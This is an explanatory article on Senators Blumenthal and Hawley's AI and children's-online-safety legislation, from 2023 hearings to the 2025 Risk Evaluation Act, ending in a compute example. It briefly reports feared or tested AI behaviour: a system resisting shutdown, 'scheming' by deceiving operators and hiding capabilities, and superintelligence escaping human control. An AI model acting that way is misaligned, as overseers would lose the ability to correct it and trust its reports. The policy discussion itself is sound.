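# Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley on AI oversight in the US Senate

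## The two senators, their subcommittee and the fight over social media

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, are US senators who have worked together on regulating artificial intelligence since 2023. In 2023 and 2024 they led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee held six hearings on AI in that time, and the two senators wrote an outline of a federal AI law. They later introduced a bill that would have the government test the most powerful AI systems before release.

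Blumenthal and Hawley disagree about most other things, but both distrust the largest technology companies. They also both think Congress left social media alone for too long and should not repeat the mistake with AI, a view they had reached before chatbots became a political subject.

### Posts in the Senate

Blumenthal lost the chair in January 2025 because the majority party chairs every Senate committee and subcommittee, and Republicans had won the majority in the November 2024 elections. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became chair and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, became ranking member, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. POPVOX's *Judiciary*, a compilation of Senate data, lists the same two leaders. Blumenthal and Hawley both stayed on as ordinary members.

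Hawley became chair of a different Judiciary panel, the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and has held later hearings on AI there. Blumenthal is also a member, and both men sit on the antitrust subcommittee. Outside Judiciary, both belong to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where Blumenthal is ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He is also the senior Democrat on Veterans' Affairs.

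### What a subcommittee can do

The privacy and technology subcommittee covers legal questions about technology and social media platforms, including online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. It can hold hearings on these subjects, call witnesses and ask companies for documents, usually by invitation or letter. Senate rules also allow subpoenas, which are legally binding demands, but a Judiciary Committee subpoena ordinarily needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. Members can use what they learn to write bills.

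The subcommittee cannot fine a company, write a regulation or pass a law. It also does not control what happens to its members' bills. The Senate refers each bill to the full committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. Bills that set rules for online platforms often go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation rather than Judiciary. The chair of the receiving committee decides whether to schedule a markup, a session where members amend a bill and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, the Senate majority leader decides whether it gets time on the floor.

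In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote for cloture, the motion that ends debate, before a simple majority can pass them. Cloture can take several days of floor time. Senators can avoid it by asking for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Once the Senate passes a bill, the House must pass the same text and the president must sign it. Any bill unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

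### Section 230

Much of the fight over social media concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under this law, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of material supplied by others, so someone harmed by a post can usually sue its author but not the site that carried it. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith.

One suit that the law blocked was *Doe v. MySpace*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. A 13-year-old girl in Texas had opened an account on MySpace, then a leading social network, by giving her age as 18. A 19-year-old man contacted her through the site, and she reported that he sexually assaulted her when they met. She and her mother sued the company for negligence, arguing that it had not taken basic steps to keep young children off the site or away from adults. The court dismissed the case, reasoning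 that the claim, however the family phrased it, sought to hold MySpace responsible for messages between its users.

Some later plaintiffs got further by suing over the product itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that showed the user's speed, after a fatal high-speed crash. The filter was the company's own work, so Section 230 did not apply. Blumenthal's main social media bill relies on a similar distinction between what users post and what companies build.

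Chatbots are a harder case because Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information from another provider, and anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as a provider. A chatbot composes sentences that no user wrote, so on one reading the company behind it is a creator of the text and has no immunity. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned toward that reading during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, but the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

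The contrary argument is that a language model reworks other people's writing in answer to a user's prompt, much as a search engine excerpts and ranks other people's pages. Courts have given search engines immunity for that. Whether a chatbot would also be immune may well depend on the output. It resembles a search engine much more when it repeats a passage from a web page than when it invents a criminal record for a real person.

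### Two former attorneys general

Both men were state attorneys general before entering the Senate, with the power to investigate and sue companies. Hawley held the office in Missouri from 2017 until January 2019. In November 2017 he opened an investigation of Google, demanding records on how it collected users' data, whether it had taken content from competitors' websites and whether it skewed search results in favor of its own services. He sent a similar demand to Facebook in April 2018, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Hawley left for the Senate without having sued either company. Missouri joined the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google in 2020, under the next attorney general.

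As a senator, Hawley introduced two bills to limit platforms' immunity under Section 230, neither of which passed. The Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act, from June 2019, would have removed immunity from the largest platforms unless they satisfied the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, that their content moderation was politically neutral. They would have had to renew this certification every two years. Critics objected that government commissioners would be judging the political balance of speech. The second bill, from June 2020, dropped the certification requirement. It would have required large platforms to promise users that they would enforce their rules in good faith, and would have let users sue for at least $5,000 if they broke that promise.

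These bills grew out of a common Republican complaint that platforms suppressed conservative opinion. Democrats more readily shared Hawley's other objections to the companies. In July 2019 he proposed banning infinite scroll and autoplay and setting a default limit of 30 minutes a day on each social media platform. His narrower ban on TikTok on federal government devices fared better. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2022, and it became law as part of a spending bill.

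Blumenthal's record is longer. As Connecticut's attorney general from 1991 to 2011, he took part in the states' antitrust suit against Microsoft and helped negotiate 2008 agreements in which MySpace and Facebook promised safety measures for children. In the Senate, he was the lead Democratic sponsor of the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, which became part of a 2018 law that removed some of Section 230's protection in sex-trafficking cases. Critics, including sex workers' groups, argued that the law drove sex workers off sites where they could screen clients.

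The two had worked together on Section 230 before they led the subcommittee. In March 2020 they joined Lindsey Graham and Dianne Feinstein in introducing the EARN IT Act, which would have exposed platforms to more lawsuits over child sexual abuse material. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved versions of it in 2020 and 2022. Opponents warned that it would discourage companies from offering encrypted messaging, and the bill never got a vote on the Senate floor.

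### Instagram and the Kids Online Safety Act

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal research from Facebook, which owned Instagram. The finding that drew the most attention was that 32 percent of teenage girls surveyed said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the research reflected its commitment to understanding young people's difficulties. According to techyes' *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Frances Haugen, the former employee who had disclosed the documents; Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri; and Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis. The survey answers showed that the company had unpublished evidence of a problem, but because they were self-reports, they could not establish how much harm Instagram caused.

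Blumenthal then chaired the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection, and Blackburn was its ranking member. During the hearings, Blumenthal said his staff had opened an Instagram account posing as a 13-year-old girl and followed some accounts about dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, he said, Instagram was recommending accounts that promoted eating disorders and self-injury. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, after five hearings with companies and advocates, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

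The core of the bill is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The version before the Senate in 2026 would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) lists these harms, which include sexual exploitation, severe threats of violence, the sale of drugs, eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and depression or anxiety with clinically diagnosable symptoms related to compulsive use. Besides social networks, the bill covers online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors are likely to use. CT Mirror (2026) reported that children and parents would be able to switch off infinite scroll and autoplay and opt out of algorithmic recommendations.

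The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 on July 30, 2024, but the bill never reached a floor vote in the House. That December, Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure a duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech," according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended, and Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in 2025.

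Blumenthal and Hawley treat this as the main evidence that Congress acts too late. The public learned of the Instagram research in 2021, and five years later no general federal duty to protect children on social media was in force. "We are done trusting Big Tech," Blumenthal wrote in a June 2026 post (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Part of the delay over KOSA comes from real disagreement about how such a law would affect speech.

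The bill's opponents argue that a company facing penalties for "harms" will remove anything that might attract a complaint, including material about being gay or about healthy eating. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has taken no position on the bill, told The Record that what counts as reasonable could change "from administration to administration." Blumenthal replies that the bill deals with design and is "content neutral," and has said it would not let the FTC or state attorneys general sue over speech. That answer is persuasive for autoplay but less so for recommendation systems, because changing one to prevent eating disorders means changing which posts a teenager sees. Some LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition after earlier revisions, according to CT Mirror, while others still object.

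Privacy groups also worry that platforms will demand identity documents or face scans to find out who is a minor. The bill expressly does not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some operators might adopt it to make sure they comply.

### The House bill and the deadlock of 2026

On June 29, 2026, the House passed a different measure, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 to 117. It would require platforms to keep "reasonable policies" against physical threats, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs and alcohol, and financial harm from deceptive practices. It has no duty of care, and its list of harms leaves out eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression and anxiety. The House text is more detailed in other respects. It would give parents and teenagers specific controls over direct messages and require parental controls for AI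 chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

Blumenthal and Blackburn called the House bill "dead on arrival." They also objected to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. "Preemption should not be a part of it, period," Blumenthal said in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). By then the House negotiators had already conceded much of this point. Their final text let states pass and enforce stricter laws, and Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, said this included state laws with a duty of care.

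A second dispute over preemption tied the children's bill to AI. Blackburn had been discussing a deal with the White House in which the administration would support KOSA and Congress would override some state AI laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Child-safety groups were uneasy about the deal, and White House officials were divided over how many state laws to override.

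KOSA's path through the Senate that summer shows how much depends on a few people. Blumenthal had left the Commerce Committee at the end of 2022 and had no vote there. At a rally in May 2026, parents who blame social media for their children's deaths chanted "Mark it up" at Ted Cruz, the committee's chair. Cruz supported the bill but gave no firm date for a markup. The committee marked up KOSA on August 5 and approved it unanimously by voice vote, which leaves no tally. The bill had 75 cosponsors by then, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Technology trade associations remained opposed. One, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, wrote to the committee that the bills on its agenda would replace parents' judgment with "prescriptive federal mandates," according to Casper's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online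 Safety Bills* (2026).

With 75 cosponsors, KOSA had more than enough support to reach 60 votes, but it lacked floor time, which the majority leader, John Thune, controlled. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, an opponent of the duty of care, told The Record that Thune might prefer to avoid the slow cloture process. Shortly before the Senate left for the midterm elections, Blumenthal tried to bypass that process by asking for unanimous consent to pass the bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request. Paul had voted against KOSA in 2024 and had warned then of a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences," in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024).

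Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on October 9 that members of both chambers were still describing the duty of care as a red line. Supporters' remaining hope was a compromise in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the next Congress on January 3, 2027. If the two chambers do not agree on a text by then, KOSA will lapse again.

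## What they said and proposed in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held hearings on AI on May 16, July 25 and September 12, 2023. In May, Blumenthal warned that a new AI agency would fail without money and scientists, and Hawley doubted that any agency could stay independent of the companies it regulated. By September, both had signed an outline for a law that would create an AI agency.

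### The three hearings

The first hearing began with a fake recording of Blumenthal warning of what happens when technology outpaces regulation. ChatGPT had written the script, and voice-cloning software had imitated his voice from his Senate speeches, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official transcript. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry.

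The July witnesses focused on future, more powerful AI systems. They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people can keep control of AI. Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

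At a September hearing on their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, the senators heard from William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The hearing took place a day before Senate leaders' first AI Insight Forum, according to Miller (2023) in *Transcript*. The forum was a closed meeting with technology executives, and Hawley pointedly thanked Smith for answering questions in public.

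### Which risks worried them

In May, Blumenthal said his "biggest nightmare" was mass unemployment. He quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied that AI would automate some jobs and create better ones. Marcus then said he doubted that unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had not named it. When Blumenthal invited a reply, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

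By July Blumenthal was talking about loss of control himself. He described his fears of an AI system that resisted being turned off, and of another that decided on its own to make a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced these fears. Amodei had told the subcommittee that a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts found that existing AI tools could supply some of the specialized knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected that AI might fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

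Blumenthal drew a stronger conclusion than the witnesses had. He said they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away." Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI for biological attacks, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take longer. Bengio said the wait could be a few years or a couple of decades. In September, Dally called uncontrollable general AI science fiction, and Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true." Dally proposed keeping a person between an AI system's output and anything that could cause grievous harm.

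Hawley worried more about the people who would control AI. In May he listed the dangers as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to free elections. He asked Altman about a paper by researchers at MIT and Google, who had found that a language model adapted to a group's news sources could predict that group's survey answers. Hawley feared that campaigns, companies or foreign governments would use such predictions to work out how to steer voters. Altman called manipulation one of his greatest concerns.

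On jobs, Hawley said IBM might lay off 7,800 people because of AI. IBM's chief executive had in fact talked about pausing hiring and about AI replacing roughly that many back-office jobs over five years, partly by leaving vacancies unfilled. In July Hawley said his priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. He questioned Amodei about computer chips made in Taiwan and about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for average pay of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. He did not ask any of the three witnesses about loss of control.

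Both senators worried about AI's effect on elections. Blumenthal's first question at the July hearing was about threats to the 2024 election, and Stuart Russell replied that AI could write disinformation tailored to a million different people "before lunch." On the day of the September hearing, Hawley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates.

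At the September hearing, Hawley pressed hardest on the risks to children. Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, and he asked Smith to raise the age limit, according to *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group. Hawley noted that the chatbot had advised one adult user to end his marriage. Smith said Microsoft had fixed that problem as soon as it learned of it, and that the technology needed real users in order to improve. Hawley objected that companies should not discover their mistakes on children. Smith promised only to consider a higher age limit.

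### Social media and trust in companies

The two senators agreed that Congress had failed on social media, but they emphasized different parts of the failure. Blumenthal, who talked mostly about delay, said Congress had missed its chance to act and children were now exposed to predators and toxic content, a problem KOSA was meant to address years late. Hawley focused on corporate ownership. He said in September that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world," and that the result was "nearly an unmitigated disaster." In July he had noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta were also powerful in AI.

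Altman resisted the comparison with social media. He told Klobuchar that ChatGPT was a tool for one person at a time, and that anything false it produced would still need social media to spread. He told Hawley that OpenAI did not sell advertising and had no reason to keep people using its products longer. When another senator asked whether that might change, he would not rule it out. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so Hawley's suspicion about where the business would go was reasonable.

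Blumenthal was more willing than Hawley to give the companies credit. He closed the May hearing by saying he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to accept rules, but added that industries often support regulation in general while opposing every actual rule. In July he praised the safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House, but in the same statement called them "unspecific and unenforceable."

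Hawley's questioning of Amodei was less friendly. He raised Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent. Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats and that Anthropic trained its models to follow written principles, including one against producing misinformation. "Do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" Hawley asked. He argued that a company could call its product ethical while using it to hold people's attention for as long as possible. He said his nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments.

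They also differed over whether to pause AI development. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hawley asked each witness at the May hearing about it and suggested to Montgomery that a pause would give companies time to develop safety standards. Altman said he saw no reason yet to stop training new models. Blumenthal opposed a halt because he said other countries would carry on.

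### An agency or the courts

In May, Lindsey Graham, the Judiciary Committee's senior Republican, proposed an agency that could grant AI companies a license and take it away. Altman and Marcus agreed, but Montgomery preferred to have existing regulators set rules for particular uses of AI.

Hawley thought an agency might work but was doubtful because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked the witnesses. Congress could create a federal private right of action, which would let people harmed by AI go to court themselves, including in class actions. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of lawsuits alone would change companies' behavior, and asked how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion.

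Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was wary of agencies too. He said Congress could create ten of them, but without enough money and scientific expertise, the companies "will run circles around them." He also said there were five regulatory failures for every success.

In July Blumenthal announced that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency." He wanted it to enforce rules and fund research into defenses against dangerous AI. He also took up Hawley's point about capture and said that private lawsuits were a good check on it. Russell and Bengio supported an agency. Bengio argued that Congress could not write all the rules into a statute because nobody could know what rules AI would need in two or three years. Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the work, as long as mandatory testing started soon.

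By September Hawley had accepted a new regulator alongside the lawsuits he wanted. His opening statement that month did not explain the change. He may have found the regulator acceptable because the framework also includes a private right of action and strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, which it describes as protection against capture.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

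Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their first joint AI bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, in June 2023. It dealt only with the courts. In May, Marcus had said it was unclear whether Section 230 protected AI companies, and Hawley had answered that Congress could easily settle the matter.

The bill would have made an exception to Section 230 for lawsuits and criminal charges that involve a service using or providing generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video. If a chatbot falsely accused a teacher of a crime and the teacher sued, its maker could no longer have asked a court to dismiss the case under Section 230. The teacher would still have had to prove a valid claim, such as defamation.

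Hawley said in July that the bill guaranteed every American the right to defend their privacy and their children's safety in court. That overstated its effect, because the bill removed one defense and did not create the new federal right to sue that he had proposed in May. But the exception was broad enough to reach beyond chatbots. A social network that used AI to edit or summarize users' posts might have lost its immunity for those posts, even if a user had written the harmful part.

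In December 2023 Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, but Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill never got a committee vote and lapsed at the end of that Congress.

### The framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is only five paragraphs long, with one for each part of the proposed law:

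- An independent oversight body would license certain AI companies. It would audit applicants, work with other enforcers and report on AI's economic effects, including on employment. Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the power to enforce the rules too.
- The oversight body and injured people could take AI companies to court for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would state that Section 230 does not cover AI. It would also directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.
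- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations.
- Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. A public database would record serious incidents.
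- Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer a review by a human. Consumers would control how AI systems used their personal data, and there would be strict limits on generative AI involving children.

The national security part led to an argument at the September hearing. Hawley wanted Microsoft to leave China. Smith said the country supplied about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and Hawley concluded that the company could afford to leave. Smith said leaving was the wrong strategy. Dally warned that if the United States restricted chip sales too tightly, foreign customers would buy from other suppliers and software developers would follow them.

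The framework devoted very little space to unemployment, Blumenthal's greatest fear. Its oversight body would have monitored AI's effects on jobs, but there was no program for displaced workers. Blumenthal acknowledged in September that the framework did not deal with the problem directly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025).

### How a license would have worked

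The licensing rules would have applied to companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to register information about their models and maintain programs for managing risks, testing before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

Under the proposal, a new company that had trained a model about as capable as GPT-4 and wanted to sell it as a chatbot and to banks would first have had to register the model and show the oversight body its four programs. The body could also have audited the company. Once licensed, the company would have had to publish information about the model's training data and weaknesses, tell users that they were talking to AI, and report serious failures. A bank that used the model to reject a loan application would have had to tell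 the applicant and offer a human review. If the chatbot revealed someone's private information, that person could have sued the developer.

The framework left out the most important step, how the oversight body would decide whether to refuse a license. It required companies to have a testing program but did not specify which tests a model had to pass or what would happen if the results were alarming. In July, Amodei had proposed a stricter rule, that every new model pass a set of safety tests before release. Smith described the framework in similar terms and compared the license to a driver's license, but the text did not require models to pass a set of tests. It also did not specify whether a company needed a license before training a model, or whether each new version needed its own.

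CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, welcomed the framework but argued that the government could not license companies properly until it had defined the harms they must prevent.

### The arguments over licensing

A common objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that are already ahead. Altman, whose company would have been among the first to need a license, acknowledged in May that a large company could bear the cost of regulation when a small one could not. Marcus added that rules might accomplish little except to "keep out the little players." Blumenthal agreed that rules could help big companies grow at the expense of competitors. This problem was especially awkward for Hawley, who most feared that a few corporations would control AI.

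The witnesses proposed licensing only the most powerful systems. Altman suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model or, as he preferred, by what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. The amount of computing is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it needs regular adjustment as training methods become more efficient. Smith also favored a threshold and told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that licenses must not be so hard to get that only a few major companies could have them. The framework set neither kind of threshold and gave only GPT-4 as an example.

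That example would have created problems for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot withdraw them after release or see how people use them, so a duty to report incidents would be difficult to meet. Dally argued that the necessary knowledge and software were already available worldwide and that access to AI should not be limited to a few powerful firms. Less than a year after the September hearing, Meta released a downloadable model that rivaled GPT-4.

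Blumenthal thought that releasing models openly benefited research but was also dangerous. He and Hawley had written to Meta about its LLaMA model, which spread online after a limited release to researchers, and he noted in July that people had modified the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio had supported open software throughout his career but wanted governments to stop companies from releasing the largest models openly. Amodei said small and medium-sized open models were mostly worth their risks, and that the ones released so far posed relatively limited dangers. He was concerned about models two or three years ahead. The framework did not mention open models.

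IBM objected that Congress should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that this could work for a general-purpose tool, because the same system could write a joke or help commit election fraud. Blumenthal told people who thought existing laws were enough that the country has safety rules for airlines and drugs and still needs separate ones for cars and medical devices.

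Hartzog criticized the proposals as too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that companies could turn into box-checking, and said transparency alone did not make anyone accountable. He wanted Congress to ban some uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. The framework would have licensed facial recognition, much of which Hartzog wanted to prohibit, but it partly met his demand for "meaningful liability" by letting victims sue. Blumenthal asked Smith whether licensing would be enough. Smith said it was indispensable for high-risk AI but could not address every problem, so agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would need to learn to assess AI themselves.

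### What became of the framework

Blumenthal told CT Insider that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. He and Hawley never introduced a bill combining the five parts of their framework, but they pursued some of its ideas separately. In 2025 they proposed a narrower bill, the Risk Evaluation Act, which returned to the idea of testing AI systems before release.

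## From the 2024 insiders' hearing to a bill for federal testing

The subcommittee held two more AI hearings in early 2024. On January 10, news publishers and broadcasters asked Congress to make AI companies pay for the journalism used to train their models. In April, witnesses discussed election deepfakes and ways to label AI-generated content.

The sixth and last AI hearing, on September 17, 2024, was about what people who had left AI companies had seen there.

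### The insiders' hearing

The witnesses were Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023; William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety research staff in February 2024; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Hawley said earlier witnesses had been executives with a financial stake in their rosy predictions, and that this hearing would start to test their promises.

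Toner (2024) said in *Written testimony* that engineers at the leading companies were seriously trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human, which outsiders tended to dismiss as science fiction or marketing. Many of the engineers thought they could succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Yet nobody had a reliable way to measure how close they were or how dangerous a model was. At some companies, the launch date determined how much safety work got done.

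Toner also wrote that OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." Blumenthal asked what she meant, and she gave two examples from press reports. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint safety board to approve releases, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before a competing Google event, and people inside the company complained that it had not fully kept its safety commitments beforehand.

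In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) said he thought a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. He told the senators he had estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about that time. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4. He also said OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and he feared that rushed testing would miss more dangerous abilities in later models.

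Both witnesses had left OpenAI after conflicts over how it was run, and the company was not there to answer them. Toner still gave a measured answer when Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release and asked her whether it was accurate. She said it could be called accurate, but the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. She thought whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public depended on how fast its research advanced.

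Toner asked Congress for transparency rules, research on measuring AI, outside audits, whistleblower protections, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. Saunders wanted independent testing before and after release, and a government office that employees could contact with concerns. He also wanted whistleblower law to cover serious risks as well as suspected crimes. OpenAI had told departing employees they would lose their equity unless they promised not to criticize it, a practice it dropped in May 2024 after press reports. Blumenthal saw that a company may break no law by failing to build safety features, so existing whistleblower protections might not cover an employee who reports it.

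Blumenthal compared the AI industry to a gold rush and the rules he wanted to the Food and Drug Administration's tests for drug safety and effectiveness. He told the witnesses that the text of a bill based on the 2023 framework would be ready "very, very shortly." As he had in 2023, he sounded more certain than the witnesses about when human-level AI would arrive. He said it was "here and now" and cited one to three years as the latest prediction, a range Toner had attributed to some insiders. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and suggested building models for specific tasks instead. Harris thought the date mattered little because licensing, liability and labeling would help with present harms as well as future ones, and Blumenthal agreed.

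Hawley was more interested in whether Altman had told the subcommittee the truth and whether competition with China was a good reason to leave AI unregulated. Toner said companies used China as an all-purpose excuse to avoid regulation.

### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) instead of the broader bill Blumenthal had promised. Hawley was the lead sponsor. The act would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

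Developers of these systems would have to participate in the program and give the secretary any material needed to carry it out. The secretary could ask for the code, the training data and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that are needed to run a copy of it. Developers could not deploy a system in interstate or foreign commerce until they had met these obligations. Deployment covers any release, sale or other access outside the developer's custody, including open-source releases. Violating either the participation rule or the deployment ban would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

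The program would test for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It would also test for significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which is much harder to assess in a laboratory. Teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to get around each system's safeguards, and outside evaluators would carry out classified assessments where feasible. Developers would receive a report on the results.

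The bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Read literally, that covers a customer-service chatbot that gives long answers after the company told it to be brief. The Energy Department would have to decide which failures were serious.

The bill does not require a system to pass the tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met required safety criteria, but the text contains no such criteria. A developer that joined the program and answered every request could apparently release a model even after alarming results. But the text does not specify what participation involves. If it includes waiting for the tests to finish, the department could delay a release for as long as the testing took,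 because the bill sets no deadline.

The senators presented the program mainly as a way to gather evidence for a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, covering standards, licensing, monitoring of computing hardware and possibly a new agency. The secretary would update the plan every year. The program would also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill describes as AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might modify itself to escape human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

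### A worked example

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

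6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

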